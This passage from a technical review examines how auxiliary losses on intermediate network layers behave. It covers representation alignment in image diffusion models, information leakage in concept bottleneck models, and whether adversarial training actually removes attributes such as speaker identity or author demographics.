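Image generators are usually scored by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's responses to generated and real images. Lower is better. The largest SiT reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million steps of ordinary training and 7.9 after 400,000 steps with REPA, hence the claimed speed-up of more than 17.5 times. The gain in final quality was smaller. With classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the effect of the requested category, REPA lowered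 the best FID from 2.06 to 1.80.

The depth of the aligned layer mattered. Yu and colleagues tried several depths in a 24-layer SiT, which had an FID of 18.8 without alignment:

| Aligned layer | Probe accuracy at that layer | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.2% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 68.1% | 10.0 |
| 10 | 68.6% | 10.5 |
| 12 | 69.4% | 11.2 |
| 14 | 70.0% | 11.6 |
| 16 | 71.1% | 12.1 |

Moving the target past layer 8 made the aligned layer easier to classify from but made the images worse. Krishna and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with phone losses in speech. Yu and colleagues think that an early target leaves the remaining layers free to work on fine detail, which a finished image needs but DINOv2's features largely lack. Even the worst depth they tried was far better than no alignment, so the harm is much milder than what Huang and colleagues found in classifiers.

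### Could the projection head do all the work?

REPA trains the projection head along with SiT, so the alignment loss can fall in two ways. SiT's activations can become more like DINOv2's features, or the head can get better at mapping activations that have hardly changed onto those features. Intermediate CTC limits the second effect because its intermediate and final layers share an output projection, whereas REPA's head has three layers and is used only for the alignment loss.

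The head cannot account for the whole effect, because it plays no part in generating images. If the loss had changed only the head and not SiT, the images would not have improved. The head also processes each patch separately, so it can reformat the information in a patch's activations but cannot add information from other patches.

Yu and colleagues also measured the activations without the head. After REPA, linear probes fitted directly to the activations were more accurate at every noise level. SiT and DINOv2 also scored higher on CKNNA, a similarity measure that checks whether two models place the same images close together.

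Later measurements found little benefit from REPA, at least when there is a lot of noise. Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, split DINOv2's features into an image-level part, the average over all patches, and a within-image part, the difference between each patch and that average. After 50,000 training steps, they fitted a new linear map from a small SiT's activations to each part. When the input was three quarters noise, REPA on its own had barely improved the prediction of either part. At the highest noise level, the activations matched the image-level part no better than a guess based on the image's category, even when read through REPA's own head, because the input didn't contain the information that the loss trained the model to predict.

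Ji and colleagues then added one extra element, or token, to the input to carry the image-level information to every layer. At generation time there is no image to take this information from, so a separate small model produces it. Using the token and REPA together raised the image-level score by 0.58, while their separate gains added up to 0.34. The alignment loss also changed which inputs the model relied on. With REPA, SiT's first block directed 67% of its attention to the token, against 31% without it, and blanking the token changed the activations of the aligned layers about three times as much as it did without REPA.

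Some of that is probably copying, since the token is the average of the features that the loss trains the layer to match. Copying can't explain the within-image part, which the token doesn't contain. On that part, the token and REPA together improved the score by 3.4 times the sum of their separate gains. The images also improved. After 400,000 steps, the small SiT's FID was 9.3 with both and 24.4 with REPA alone.

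The design of the head still makes a difference. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, found that the standard head blurs the contrast between patches, so some of the target's spatial structure doesn't reach SiT. They replaced it with a single convolutional layer, which looks at neighbouring patches together. FID after 100,000 steps fell only from 19.1 to 18.5 with DINOv2 as the teacher, but from 32.4 to 25.0 with another vision model, PE-Core-G. *Divide and Conquer* (2026), which applies alignment to models that predict video together with depth and object outlines, uses small, simple heads so that any gain must come from the alignment, not the head's capacity. More elaborate heads gave a worse balance of alignment and computation.

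### What the generator takes from the target

Singh and colleagues tested 27 vision models as targets and found that a model's classification accuracy under a linear probe was only weakly correlated with the resulting FID (0.26 in absolute value). Yu and colleagues had earlier found that models whose features were better for classification also made better targets. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, PE-Core-G had 82.8% accuracy and gave an FID of 32.3, while a smaller relative tuned for spatial tasks had 53.1% accuracy and gave a better (lower) FID of 21.0. SAM2, a model for outlining objects, was also a better target than PE-Core-G, although its features reach only about 24% accuracy.

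Spatial structure predicted FID much better. Singh and colleagues' simplest measure of it is the average similarity between nearby patches minus that between distant ones. Across the 27 models, this measure and three like it had absolute correlations with FID of about 0.85 to 0.89.

Correlations across different models can mislead, because the models differ in many ways at once. Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only how much of DINOv2's summary of the whole image was mixed into the features of every patch. As the amount increased, probe accuracy on the features rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. The features had become a worse training target for generation because the patches now resembled one another too much.

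They also tried the reverse, subtracting the average over patches from the target. Together with the convolutional head, this lowered FID from 32.4 to 18.2 with PE-Core-G and from 19.1 to 17.0 with DINOv2. Most of the advantage with DINOv2 had gone by 400,000 steps, when FID was 7.8 without the changes and 7.5 with them. Ji and colleagues aligned one part of the features at a time and similarly found that most of REPA's improvement in FID came from the within-image part.

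Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* that if relations between patches are what matters, the loss should target them directly. REPA's loss scores each patch alone. Their loss adds a term that compares the similarity of every pair of patches in SiT with the similarity of the same pair in DINOv2. After 400,000 steps, the added term reduced FID from 24.4 to 20.5 in the small SiT and from 7.9 to 7.2 in the largest.

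Their argument goes too far in one respect. REPA's loss does constrain the relations between patches, because if every patch matched its target perfectly, all the pairwise similarities would match too. But the match is never perfect, and two sets of patches can be equally far from their targets on average while one preserves the layout of the image and the other scrambles it. The pairwise term distinguishes the two. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), SARA, another variant of REPA, started from the related finding that patch-by-patch alignment works but disrupts the internal structure of the representation.

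Probe accuracy is therefore a poor summary of what alignment does to a layer. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), the generator works directly on a vision model's features instead of on compressed images, so its activations are rich in category information from the start. Adding REPA with the same vision model as the target left the peak accuracy of a linear probe for image category almost unchanged, but it altered how similar the patches were to one another.

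### When alignment stops helping

In *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) switched off the alignment loss partway through training. Compared with leaving it on, this made the largest SiT worse when done after 100,000 steps but better when done after 400,000.

They looked for the reason by comparing the gradients of the denoising and alignment losses. The cosine between two losses' gradients is positive when a step that lowers one loss tends to lower the other, and negative when the losses conflict. For nearly clean images, where the model is working on texture and fine detail, the cosine started slightly positive, dropped to around zero and turned negative after about 400,000 steps. They attribute this to DINOv2 having learned to recognise things and therefore ignoring fine detail, which the generator eventually has to produce. In support of this, REPA's early speed-up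 was almost the same when DINOv2 saw only blurred versions of the images.

The gradient evidence is weaker than it seems. Even at 100,000 steps the cosine was no more than 0.07 for these nearly clean images, so the two losses were close to unrelated from early on. The experiment that switched alignment off partway through training is more persuasive, though the size of the benefit is unclear. The biggest difference Wang, Zhao and colleagues report is for a version that also aligns attention maps. At 500,000 steps, its FID was 8.1 with the alignment losses left on and 5.3 with both switched off at 250,000. But at 400,000 steps, the model that kept the losses had the better score, 5.5 against 7.3. Because the scores vary so much between checkpoints, the gap at 500,000 steps may exaggerate the benefit.

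Keeping the REPA loss on too long seems mostly to waste training time rather than ruin the model. In Yu and colleagues' longest run, the loss stayed on throughout and FID still improved, from 7.9 at 400,000 steps to 5.9 at 4 million. With guidance, Wang, Zhao and colleagues' method reached an FID of 1.42 after 500 passes through the training data, while REPA took 800 to reach the same score.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*. They found that an ordinary SiT, trained without any alignment, learns DINOv2's simpler features but almost none of its most abstract ones. Each DINOv2 layer repeats much of the one below, so they isolated what each layer adds and tested how much of that a linear map could recover from SiT's activations. The map recovered about 20% of the variance for layer 3, where features are simpler, but less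 than 5% for the more abstract layers 9 and 12, even after 400,000 steps.

They then ran fourteen short training runs, each aligning SiT to a different target or at a different layer. Alignment helped more when SiT lacked more of the target beforehand, with a rank correlation of 0.92. It helped less when SiT was already more similar to the target (−0.85), and aligning to the target SiT had already learned best made FID slightly worse. Greater agreement between the gradients also went with less benefit, so it is not a useful guide to where to align, even if it helps decide when to stop.

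If alignment helps by supplying what the model lacks, it should stop helping once the model has learned what it can from the target. Wang, Chen and colleagues' method, RARE, therefore tracks how far SiT's projected features are from the target and phases the loss out when that distance stops shrinking. On the small SiT, it reached a better FID than REPA and than Wang, Zhao and colleagues' method. Developers of larger models have started to turn alignment off by hand. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), which describes a video generator, used REPA while training on images and low-resolution video, then switched it off before moving to higher resolution.

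## Does a layer trained to be interpretable hold only what it appears to hold?

Speech and image researchers mostly supervise middle layers to make a model more accurate, and any gain in readability is a by-product. Other researchers supervise layers specifically to make them readable. A person can usually read the intended property from the resulting layer, but its units often carry other information too, and later layers use it.

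### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to describe an image before classifying it. One layer of their bird classifier has 112 units, and an extra loss trains each unit to predict one attribute, or concept, such as a wing colour or a beak shape. The rest of the network receives only those 112 scores and uses them to pick one of 200 species. This layer consists only of the scores, whereas the supervised layers in the speech and image models of the previous sections could also hold information that the extra classifier ignored.

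Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for a black wing, 0.1 for a red wing and 0.8 for a cone-shaped beak. If species A has weights of 2, −1 and 1 for these concepts, its total is 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 2.5. Species B, with weights of −1, 3 and 1, gets −0.9 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.2, so the model predicts A. A birdwatcher who can see that the wing is red changes the first two scores to 0 and 1. The totals become −0.2 and 3.8, and the prediction changes to B. Correcting the model this way is called intervention, and it is the main attraction of the design.

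Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such a model. In independent training, the species classifier learns from the true concepts, separately from the concept layer. In sequential training, the concept layer is trained first, and the classifier learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together from the species loss plus λ times the concept losses, with λ = 0.01 for the bird task.

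| Training | Species error | Average concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

An ordinary network trained with the concepts as an auxiliary loss did better still, with a species error of 16.2%. But correcting a concept in that network doesn't change the species prediction, which doesn't depend on the concept predictions.

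They also trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with their true values cut the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a model trained to predict the concepts and the grade jointly, with a small weight (λ) on predicting the concepts, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

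### How a concept score carries extra information

Corrections can backfire because a joint model can lower its species loss by slightly distorting its concept scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts don't distinguish them. Suppose the model scores cats 0.97 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and dogs the other way round. The classifier can then subtract the tail score from the fur score and multiply by 200, which gives +4 for a cat and −4 for a dog. A sigmoid converts these values to 98% confidence in the right animal.

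Compared with scoring 0.97 for both concepts, the distortion raises the concept loss by only about 0.02, while it reduces the loss on the animal's name from 0.69 (a 50/50 guess) to 0.02. Now suppose a person confirms that a dog has fur and sets that score to 1. The difference becomes 1 − 0.97 = 0.03, and the model answers "cat" with 99.8% confidence, because the correct edit overwrote the information that the classifier was using.

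This is called leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for it by training joint knee models with a single-unit bottleneck, each for one concept, and comparing them with an oracle that predicted the grade from that concept's true value. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were all between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten concepts. So a unit trained to predict one concept carried most of the information the model needed to grade the knee.

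Under sequential training, the concept layer gets no gradient from the grade, and the errors were much closer to the oracle's, though still slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts. Some information may therefore leak even then.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that a layer trained to predict chosen concepts can also hold other information. The researchers trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits. The right answer was always no, so the true labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, trained on the first network's two scores, told odd from even with 69% accuracy. A score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so it also reflects other aspects of the image's appearance.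 Both scores correlated strongly with position along the direction in which the images varied most (−0.72 and −0.67), and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept units for only two of the numbers. The true values of those two concepts determine the label when they agree, but when they disagree, the label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so they can predict it with an AUC of at most 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999, and each of its units also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

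Mahinpei and colleagues tried two natural fixes, and both failed. They added a spare unit to take up the missing concept, but it didn't do so consistently. They also tried concept whitening, which makes the concepts' representations uncorrelated, but each representation could still predict the other concepts. This is possible because uncorrelated variables can depend on each other. For example, if x is spread symmetrically around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².

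### Hard concepts, side channels and leakage scores

If small differences between scores carry the extra information, one remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Havasi and colleagues compared these "hard" models with the usual "soft" ones. They also built an autoregressive version, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts it has already predicted, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. They counted the concept predictions as correct only if all 112 were correct.

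| Bird model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model with λ = 0.01 was good at naming species but almost always got at least one concept wrong. Even Koh and colleagues' average concept error of 3.1% means three or four wrong concepts per photograph. As users corrected more concepts, the soft joint models quickly became less accurate, while the hard models became more accurate.

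The hard models' results are less reassuring than they look, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, to reduce noise. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that each species then has its own combination of concepts. A network could recognise the species by any means, fill in that species' concepts, and let the classifier identify the species from those yes-or-no values. The autoregressive model's two accuracies are nearly identical, as one would expect if it did this, but a model that recognised each concept directly could produce the same numbers.

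The majority-vote labels match the original annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, partly because a leg or wing may be out of sight. A model that predicted only what was visible would therefore match the majority-vote labels about 82% of the time, but Koh and colleagues' models matched them about 97% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original annotations alone, and the best one identified the species correctly in only 37.5% of photographs. That figure is a rough reference point rather than an upper limit, because a single crowd worker annotated each image and the annotations are noisy, but it is far below the 70% or more usually reported for concept models.

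*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it holds all the information about a concept, and minimal if it holds nothing else. The ordinary concept loss rewards only sufficiency. The paper's "minimal" concept bottleneck models are designed to achieve both.

Other researchers have tried to measure leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as what happens when a concept's representation has more mutual information with the label than the true concept does. In the cat and dog example, with equal numbers of each, the true value of "fur" carries no information about the animal, while the distorted score carries one bit. Researchers have to estimate task leakage in real models. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an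 estimator mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier it used.

A low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and a variant called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) have a partial bypass of this kind, since they give each concept a vector as well as a score. CEMs that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the per-image annotations named the species correctly 67.5% of the time. Linear probes predicted the species with 52.2% accuracy from the concept scores and 68.6% from the vectors, so a person who read only the scores would miss much of what the model used.

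Havasi and colleagues make the bypass explicit. They add a side channel of unnamed units, 100 of them for the birds, which users can leave out when they want a prediction based on the named concepts alone. The side channel made up for missing concepts, and corrections to the named ones stayed about as effective, except in bird models trained with only one or two groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel might duplicate the named concepts, and suggested an adversarial loss to prevent it. (The next section asks whether such losses really remove information.)

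### Arranging units and changing their selectivity

Speech researchers Wu, Gales and colleagues (2018) tried to make whole layers readable at a glance. In *Improving Interpretability and Regularisation in Deep Learning*, they arranged the 1,024 units of each hidden layer in a 32 × 32 grid and gave each of 46 English phones a place on it, with acoustically similar phones close together. Their method, activation regularisation, adds a loss during training. When the input is an "aa" sound, this loss pushes the layer's activity to peak at the place for "aa" and fall off smoothly around it. In a picture of the third hidden layer, the units around "aa" are visibly more active than the rest.

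Word error fell slightly on two sets of broadcast news, from 12.5% to 11.9% and from 10.7% to 10.3%. On the first set, a loss that used no phones and only made neighbouring units behave alike produced about half of that gain. On a Wall Street Journal development set, the best weight for the extra loss cut error from 10.0% to 9.7%, but a weight 2.5 times as large raised it to 10.6%.

A network could activate the right region using units that have little effect on the next layer. The best version of the method makes this harder, because it multiplies each unit's activity by the size of its outgoing weights before comparing it with the target. But the evidence that the grid is readable is still just the pictures. A stronger test would be to silence the "aa" region and check whether the recogniser then misses that sound. The region must also hold information beyond "aa", since the Wall Street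 Journal recogniser has to distinguish about 3,000 finer categories of sound, not just 46 phones.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether image classifiers need readable units in the first place. People often interpret a unit by the class it responds to most, so they measured each unit's class selectivity:

> selectivity = (average activity for its top class − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

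A unit whose activation averages 0.6 for cats and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity of (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The training loss included the network's average selectivity, with a weight that could push selectivity up or down.

Lowering selectivity did surprisingly little harm. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, cutting average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. A 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% in accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its normal level. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest strength tested, and at the highest, the Tiny ImageNet model's accuracy fell to about 25%.

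The networks could have satisfied this loss just by rotating the representation, so that weighted sums of units were as selective as single units had been. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. Using a similarity measure that ignores rotations, they found that low-selectivity networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another. They also searched for the most selective weighted sums in each network. These became less selective as the training against selectivity got stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they barely changed.

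So the loss changed the representations themselves, not just their coordinates. The networks still classified well, so the class information was still there, spread across units that each responded to several classes. The selectivity index misses this information because it gives low scores to units that carry a little information about many classes. Someone looking for a "cat unit" might find none and wrongly conclude that the network couldn't recognise cats.

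### Training for a cleaner explanation

The target can also be the explanation rather than a layer. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a model's output, usually by computing the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel or word. These maps are often speckled with noise. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, tried to clean them up by changing the model. At each training step, they find the features with the smallest gradients, replace them (with random values, in the case of pixels), and run the model again:

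> total loss = task loss + λ × KL divergence between the outputs for the original and masked inputs, with λ = 1

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of output probabilities are identical, so the model learns to give the same answer without the features that mattered least. The resulting maps look much cleaner, with most highlighted pixels on the object instead of the background.

A cleaner saliency map isn't necessarily more faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others, and notes that looking at a map can't establish this. The usual test is to remove the highlighted features and see how much the output changes. But a photograph with pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail for that reason alone. Ismail and colleagues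 therefore ran this test only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where removed pixels can naturally be replaced with the black background. As features were removed, accuracy fell faster in models trained with their method than in ordinarily trained ones, with every saliency method they tried. For their photographs of birds and everyday objects, they show only that the maps and gradients look cleaner.

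The text experiments used two scores. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the highlighted words are removed (higher is better). Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain (lower is better). With plain gradients on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240 and sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013. The sufficiency result is weaker evidence, because the training had already taught the model to keep its answer when the less important words were gone. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency improved from 0.420 to 0.387, but randomly chosen words did better, at 0.366.

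The results also depended on the architecture. On synthetic time series, where the researchers knew which inputs mattered, saliency maps became more precise under all six saliency methods for a convolutional network, but less precise under five of the six for Transformers. Saliency-guided training made explanations more faithful in some settings, but a cleaner map does not reliably indicate a more faithful explanation.

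### Does the score depend on the right evidence?

A removal test can also show whether a concept's score depends on the part of the image the concept describes. Margeloiu and colleagues had found saliency maps for "wing pattern" that covered the whole bird, even in an independently trained model, though they cautioned that saliency methods might not suit concept models. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the bird. In a CEM, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet the same blurring changed the model's choice of species in 19.4% of cases.

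They also built a model in which each concept score could draw on only a 33 × 33 pixel patch of the image, and trained it on concepts alone. A linear probe could then recover the species from the scores with 43% accuracy, compared with 72% when the scores could draw on the whole image. Adding the species loss back raised species accuracy to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Even the restricted model often relied on the wrong part of the image. For concepts about the head, the most influential patch was near the head 80% of the time, but for concepts about the body it was near the body only 18% of the time. Usually it was near the head instead. Heads are distinctive, and every bird of a species had the same labels, so recognising the head was enough to predict the colour of the belly. Training on the per-image annotations instead changed the figures to 59% for the head and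 46% for the body.

A concept loss can therefore make a property accurately readable from a unit on images like those in training, but it does not guarantee that the unit holds nothing else or that its score is based on the right evidence. High concept accuracy also does not show that the model will respond sensibly when someone corrects a score. This has to be tested by making corrections, and when Koh and colleagues did so, they found a joint model that got worse.

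## Does training a layer to hide an attribute remove it?

An adversarial loss trains a layer to hide an attribute, which is the opposite of what a concept loss does. Developers use it to remove information they don't want in the layer, such as a speaker's identity or the race of a tweet's author. In most of the experiments below, the attribute stayed partly readable even when the classifier used in training could no longer detect it. How much remained depended on how strong that classifier was, whether the main task needed the attribute, and how the layer was read afterwards.

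### Reversing the gradient

The network has three parts. An encoder turns the input into a hidden representation h. A task head predicts the label from h, for example the transcript of a recording. The adversary, another classifier, predicts the attribute from the same h. Training pursues two goals at once:

> min over encoder and task head, max over adversary: task loss − λ × adversary's loss

Because of the minus sign, maximising this expression over the adversary's weights minimises the adversary's loss, so the adversary gets better at finding the attribute. Minimising the expression over the encoder's weights raises that loss while keeping the task loss small.

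In 2015 Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced the gradient reversal layer, which does both in one training step. It sits between h and the adversary, passing h on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplying the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Suppose the adversary's loss rises by 0.5 for each unit that some activation increases. Ordinary training would lower the activation, which would help the adversary. With λ = 0.2, the layer turns 0.5 into −0.1, so the update raises the activation unless the task loss adds a gradient greater than 0.1.

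The adversary then adapts to the new activations, and the cycle repeats. Ideally it ends with the adversary guessing at random, since anyone could reverse its answers if it were always wrong about a yes-or-no attribute. But when the adversary is at chance, h may no longer contain the attribute, or h may still contain it in a form that this adversary hasn't learned to detect.

### Known speakers and new ones

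In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) considered a system in which a phone runs the encoder and sends only h to a company's servers, which turn it into text. They wanted h to contain the words but not the speaker's identity.

They first trained a speech recogniser on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, then trained it further on about 100 hours from 251 speakers, with an adversary trained to identify the speaker. Afterwards they used two methods to measure how much speaker information remained.

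The first measure was how often the adversary could identify which of 251 speakers had made a new recording. Before testing it, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the adversary for five more epochs so that it could adapt to the frozen encoder. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time.

The second was verification, with speakers who were not in the training data. A verification system decides whether the voice in a recording matches a sample of a known person's speech. A stricter threshold for a match makes the system accept fewer false matches but miss more true ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. An EER of 0% means the system makes no errors and 50% is chance, so a higher EER means better privacy.

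| What the classifiers read | Word error | Known speakers named | EER, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio features, before the encoder | – | 93.1% | 5.72% |
| Encoder, no adversarial loss | 10.9% | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| Encoder, adversarial weight 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| Encoder, adversarial weight 2 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 19.56% |

The adversarial loss almost removed the speaker's identity by the first measure, but by the second it made identity slightly easier to verify, for both men and women. The test had 997 true matches, so the change in EER means the system missed about 195 of them instead of 230. With only 29 enrolled speakers, part of that change could be chance, but these figures give no evidence that new speakers gained any privacy.

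Srivastava and colleagues suggest several reasons. The adversary learned to identify speakers rather than verify them. It may also have been too small, 251 speakers may have been too few, or the adversarial weight may have been wrong. They leave these possibilities for later work.

The two measures also used classifiers of very different strength. For the verification test, the researchers trained a new system on each encoder's output, using nearly 1,400 hours of speech (much of it copies with added noise). They trained the adversary on about 100 hours, and its five extra epochs started from weights the encoder had already been trained to defeat. It is unclear how much of the discrepancy comes from the new speakers and how much from the stronger classifier.

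The table also shows that ordinary training had already hidden a good deal of speaker information, raising the EER from 5.72% to 23.07%. *To Reverse the Gradient or Not* (Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2018) also found that speakers became harder to classify at deeper layers of a 17-layer recogniser trained on the Wall Street Journal corpus, with or without a speaker loss.

Adi and colleagues wanted to know whether a speech recogniser benefits more from losing the speaker's identity or from keeping it. Other researchers had tried both, using methods that differ only in the sign of the gradient. Adi and colleagues attached a speaker classifier after layer 2, 8 or 15, and for each layer trained one version with the gradient reversed (adversarial) and one without (cooperative). On the test set, word error was 5.9% with no speaker loss, 5.6% to 5.8% with the adversarial loss and 5.7% to 5.9%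 with the cooperative loss. On the development set, all six versions did slightly worse than the plain recogniser.

Opposite losses thus had nearly the same effect on accuracy. Adi and colleagues think both worked as regularisers, constraining the weights in a way that reduces overfitting. A recogniser may therefore improve under an adversarial loss without losing information about the speaker, so better accuracy doesn't show that the information is gone.

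### What a new classifier can recover

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports a cleaner test of whether an adversary's score can be trusted. The encoders read tweets and predicted either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The adversary predicted the tweet author's race, gender or age group. The race labels were estimated from location and wording. The data was balanced, so the task labels gave no clue to the attribute and random guessing would be right half the time.

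After training, they discarded the adversary and trained a new classifier, which they called the attacker, on the finished encoder's output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
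| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries had finished within four points of 50% in every case. An accuracy of 56% is too far above 50% to be luck, which accounts for only about one point either way with 10,000 test tweets. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for race was even more accurate, at 59.7%.

The encoder failed to fully hide the attributes even in the tweets it was trained on, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the failure. When Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested attackers only on those tweets, the attackers recovered the attributes with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%.

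Rare words may be part of the explanation. For some tweets, at least nine of ten attackers correctly predicted the author's race. These tweets often contained unusual spellings, such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", and their words were significantly rarer than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word gets few updates, so adversarial training may never affect it. However, rare words can't be the full explanation, because when Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of one encoder with the upper part of another, most of the leakage came from the upper part.

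A stronger adversary hid attributes better, up to a point. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8% in the sentiment model. For gender, an adversary with 8,000 hidden units instead of 300 lowered it from 58.5% to 55.4%, but larger adversaries didn't help with race. No setting removed an attribute completely, and the strongest settings, ten adversaries or λ = 5, stopped the sentiment model from learning its task.

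An adversary is at a disadvantage compared with a later classifier of the same design, because it has to follow an encoder that keeps changing, while the later classifier can study a fixed one. (The next section explains in general how information can move out of a probe's sight.)

### When the attribute and the task are correlated

Balanced data makes removal easier than it usually is in practice. When Elazar and Goldberg made the writers' race correlate with sentiment, an attacker trained on balanced data recovered race with 60.6% accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 56.0% without the correlation. With the correlation, larger adversaries raised the figure to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

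*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) explains why a probe for one attribute can also rely on another that is correlated with it. Suppose a layer has one feature for gender and one for profession, and the two are correlated in the data. A probe for gender will usually put some weight on profession as well. The paper proves that this can happen even when the gender feature alone gives 100% accuracy, because the extra weight can widen the margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples.

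Removing what such a probe reads then damages the wrong feature. Take two people with the same profession score, 1, and gender scores of 2 and −2, and a probe with weights of 0.8 on gender and 0.6 on profession. Deleting the probe's direction means subtracting from each person's scores the part that lies along (0.8, 0.6):

> (2, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, −0.32)
>
> (−2, 1) + 1.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.2, 1.6)

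The two profession scores were equal before the "removal" but have opposite signs after it, so a classifier that reads only the profession score would then treat the two people differently because of their gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a widely used method that fits a linear probe, deletes its direction and repeats. They started with classifiers that ignored the unwanted concept, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. One task was to tell whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of words like "never" and "nobody". INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the concept and label were correlated at all. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

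Stopping training early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task where sentence length was the unwanted concept, a classifier saved when its accuracy began to drop depended on length more than the original classifier had. Changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear network, that an encoder that keeps some of the concept can give the adversary exactly the same accuracy as one that keeps none, while separating the task classes by a wider margin. Training will then favour the first encoder. The adversary's accuracy doesn't show whether the concept's own features remain, because if concept and label agree in 80% of examples, anything that predicts the label well also predicts the concept about 80% of the time.

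To find out whether the trained classifiers still used the concept, they looked at examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without a negative word:

> spuriousness = |1 − accuracy on these examples / accuracy of a classifier that never learned to use the concept|

If the two accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. When adversarial training was applied to a contradiction classifier that didn't use the concept, the classifier learned to use it.

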